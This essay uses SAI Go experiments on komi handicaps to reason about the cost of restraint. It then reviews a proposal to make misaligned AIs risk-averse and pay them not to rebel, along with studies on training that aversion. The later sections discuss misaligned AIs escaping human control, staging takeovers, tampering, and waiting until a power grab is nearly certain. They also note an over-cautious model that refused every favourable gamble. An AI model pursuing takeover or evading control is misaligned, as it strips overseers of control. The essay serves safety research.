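Morandin and colleagues measured how a fixed loss of points affects a strong player. They moved the komi against their three strong SAI networks, which can play at any komi because they estimate a whole curve of win probabilities. With a two-point handicap, a strong network received 5.5 points instead of 7.5 as White and had to overcome 9.5 as Black. Each strong network played half its games with each colour, against a copy of itself and three weaker networks. The measure was the average share of games that the strong networks won.

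| Points given away | Weakest opponent | Second weakest | Third weakest | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 81.3% | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 84.0% | 52.5% | 22.8% |
| 4 | 83.9% | 73.8% | 23.6% | 14.7% |
| 6 | 64.4% | 50.6% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| 8 | 16.4% | 5.6% | 2.1% | 2.3% |

The handicap that makes the games even measures the stronger player's surplus. It is about 7 points against the weakest opponent, 6 against the next weakest, 2 against the third and none when the player faces a copy of itself.

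If a rule of restraint makes a program lose an average of 0.05 points per move, it would lose 2 points, the value of a single intersection, over 40 moves of its own, a long game on a 9 by 9 board. The program would still win 93.8% of its games against the weakest opponent. Against the third weakest, its win rate would fall from 72% to about half, and against an equal, from 49.0% to 22.8%.

Giving up two points roughly halves the odds of beating the weakest opponent, from about 32 to 1 to about 15 to 1, and divides the odds of beating an equal by about three. The reduction is of similar size in both cases, but it is easy to underestimate against the weakest opponent because the win probability starts so close to 100% that it barely changes. Programs that are ahead are careless about points for the same reason.

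A surplus can hide the effect of giving away points. Playing White against the weakest network, the strong networks won 96.7% of their games with no handicap, 97.7% after giving away two points and 96.5% after giving away four. The experiment detected no loss from four points of restraint. When the same networks played Black, which starts slightly behind at a komi of 7.5, their win rate fell from 97.3% to 71.3%.

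A surplus can also run out quickly. In a second experiment, the weakest network started with two stones on the board and the strong networks, as White, received only half a point of komi. The strong networks won only one game in total. White needed 10.5 points of komi to make the games roughly even again.

As two equal players improve, giving up the same small number of points should change the result of more of their games. If SAI's estimate of the fair komi is right, a perfect White wins by only half a point, so it would lose every game against a perfect Black if it gave up one intersection.

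The table's figures are noisy. With a two-point handicap against the third-weakest network, the three strong networks' win rates had a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points, and the second-weakest network appears to do slightly worse when it receives two points than when it receives none. But the drop in win rate against a copy is much larger than the variation between the networks, and each increase in the handicap lowers the win rate further.

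### Whether lost points are like komi

The calculation assumes that giving up two points over a game is equivalent to starting with two points less komi, which is only an approximation. A program with a komi handicap accounts for it from the first move and can take risks to make up for it. If a program instead loses points by following a rule, it may not account for the loss in advance, and the rule may forbid the risks that would win the points back.

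The losses would also be uneven. A program that chooses at random among its best moves might lose nothing on 39 moves and then lose a whole group of stones on the fortieth, where only one move saves the group. An average loss of 0.05 points per move would not show this. An opponent that knew the rule could steer the game towards such positions, just as the attackers that beat KataGo steered games towards positions KataGo misjudged. A komi handicap gives an opponent nothing similar to exploit.

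The approximation can also overestimate how many wins restraint loses. If the program gives up points mostly in endgames it has already won, it may lose no wins. The effect depends on when the rule applies, and a designer could switch it off in close positions, much as Morandin and colleagues switched off score-seeking when SAI was behind. But the agent would then be unrestrained exactly when it was under pressure.

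AlphaGo's half-point win against Ke Jie is weak evidence of how well restrained agents would do, because AlphaGo had a large advantage and no rule requiring restraint. It could stop giving up points as soon as they mattered, while a restrained agent has to keep holding back even then.

### Contests without a final count

Restraint can also be a greater disadvantage outside games, because most contests there lack rules that bind both sides equally, as Go's do. If the maximizer and the quantilizer from the tampering example played each other, the quantilizer would nearly always lose, however much better it was at Go, because the maximizer would tamper and the quantilizer rarely would. The more an unrestrained opponent can do that the restrained agent won't, the less the restrained agent's skill helps it. But if people reliably punish agents for breaking rules, the agent that keeps the rules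 may do better.

A game of Go also ends, so a strong player who meets the weakest network once can give up two points with little added risk, since its chance of losing rises only from 3.0% to 6.2%. But if it had to win 20 such games in a row, giving up two points in each would lower its chance from 54% to 28%. An agent that must survive an endless series of contests therefore needs a much larger surplus than it would for a single game.

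Finally, a win in Go is permanent. A leader in business or war can still lose what it has, so it may never reach the point where every reasonable move is safe and slack moves do no harm. For the same reason, a restrained agent that falls behind may get another chance. The comparison with Go fits best when one side can win something permanent, such as irreversible control.

### AIs that dislike risk

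One recent proposal would make AIs cautious by shaping what they want instead of limiting how hard they search. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest training AIs to value each additional dollar or unit of computing power less than the one before.

Thornley and MacAskill worry about misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. If such an AI openly pursued its goal, the developers would probably modify it or shut it down. Like a player who is behind, it therefore has little to lose by trying to escape human control. Thornley and MacAskill would give it something to lose by paying it and letting it spend the money on whatever it likes, subject to some vetting.

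For a risk-neutral AI, this would be hopelessly expensive. If it thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would turn down any offer of less than half the universe. A risk-averse AI might have this utility for wealth $w$ in dollars:

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-rw}, \qquad r = 0.01.$$

Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change as it gets richer. Suppose that a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, and that it puts the chance of successful rebellion at $s$ and the chance that humans keep their promise to pay at $q$. Success is worth at most 1, however much it brings. The AI therefore prefers a payment of $x$ dollars if

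$$q\,(1 - e^{-rx}) > s, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad x > \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{q}{q - s}.$$

With $s = 0.50$ and $q = 0.51$, the payment must be about \$394, which Forethought converts to a wage of about ten cents a day. With $q = 0.9$ it would be about \$81. But if the AI thinks rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as humans are to pay, no payment is enough, so the proposal doesn't cover AIs that are almost certain they could take over. Thornley and MacAskill hope that earlier, weaker AIs would accept such deals and help make later ones safe.

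### How a risk-averse agent plays from behind

This agent is still a full optimizer. In a reply to readers of its newsletter, Forethought points out that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximizing expected utility, and calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem. Like a win probability, the agent's utility flattens near 1, and at \$1,000 it is already 0.99995.

The two agents differ when they are behind. The win-maximizer's S-shaped curve bends upwards there, so a wider spread of results helps it, whereas the risk-averse agent's curve bends downwards everywhere, so a wider spread always hurts it.

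For example, an agent can take \$40 for sure or flip a coin for \$100. A risk-averse agent that values the coin flip at about \$38 always takes the \$40. A win-maximizer that needs at least \$100 in total to win chooses based on how much it already has.

| Money so far | Win-maximizer | Risk-averse agent | Risk-neutral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$0 | Flips the coin | Takes \$40 | Flips the coin |
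| \$60 | Takes \$40 | Takes \$40 | Flips the coin |
| \$100 | Doesn't care | Takes \$40 | Flips the coin |

Thornley and MacAskill consider the first row the dangerous one, because an AI with nothing to lose has the most reason to gamble. An AI that cared only about ending up in control, much as AlphaGo maximizes only its chance of winning, would refuse every payment that left humans in charge.

Under the proposal, an agent with $r = 0.01$ refuses every coin flip that could lose it \$70 or more, even if the prize is the whole universe, because the loss outweighs any possible gain. Forethought counts this as a safety benefit, since an AI that avoids risky investments would struggle to grow rich enough to take control gradually. But a rival that accepts good risks would soon have far more money.

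Thornley and MacAskill reply that the aversion applies only to the AI's own wealth. Hedge funds already pay cautious traders in ways that make them take sensible risks with the fund's money, and developers could do the same with AIs. This would remove much of the competitive disadvantage wherever developers can judge the work. They suggest paying later for work that is hard to judge, such as safety research. Paying after five years would raise the \$394 to about \$633. Critics object that people can't buy better work than they can measure, and a promise to pay in five years helps only if the AI believes the developers will be able to judge its work by then and will pay.

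### Training the aversion

Developers can offer an AI small gambles in training, but not a real chance to take over the world, so they need the caution it learns on small gambles to carry over. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model trained to choose cautiously when the stakes were low. Forethought reports that the caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to questions about astronomical sums.

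Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a less direct method on four larger open models. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, showed one to a copy of each model, and trained the original to respond as the copy would. None of the training prompts used the test's format, a menu of options with numerical probabilities.

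The researchers then changed the format, for instance by hiding the decision inside a longer task or replacing numbers with words like "likely". Averaged over four such changes, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on the original kind of question did so 46% to 57% of the time. But on the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, so the character method's advantage isn't consistent.

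Too much caution is also dangerous. Suppose an AI can either steal \$10 with 99% certainty or cooperate for a 51% chance of \$394. With $r = 0.01$ it cooperates, but if $r$ is above about 0.07 it steals. Dhoot and colleagues found that their largest Gemma model turned down every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards. The models' choices were all hypothetical, so they are limited evidence of what a model would do if it could gain real power.

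### What critics say about rivals

Some critics worry that a risk-averse AI might wait until a takeover was nearly certain to succeed, while a reckless one might try early, fail, and give people a clear warning. Defenders answer that an early attempt might also succeed, and that a cautious AI could be paid to reveal its goals in the meantime. The critics also think people would take a failed takeover more seriously than evidence from a deal. Defenders disagree, because anyone with access to the AI could give it some money, tell it to donate the money to a charity, and watch it do something else. How much the waiting matters depends on how well developers use the time.

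Another objection is that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an AI believes that other AIs elsewhere are about to seize power and that this would make its wages worthless, a power grab could be its least risky option. In the formula, the rivals lower $q$, the chance that cooperation pays, and a larger wage can't make up for the drop once $q$ falls to $s$.

A related criticism concerns winner-takes-all contests. Suppose the AI cares about some outcome that depends entirely on who wins a war. Small amounts of money are then almost useless to it, because resources become valuable only when they are enough to make victory plausible. Its utility for resources is S-shaped, like a win probability, so an AI that is behind should gamble, even though it dislikes risk in the outcome it cares about.

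Defenders accept this reasoning but doubt that the situation is likely. They argue that if the AI estimates even a fairly small chance that modest resources could soften a defeat, it has something to protect and becomes cautious again.
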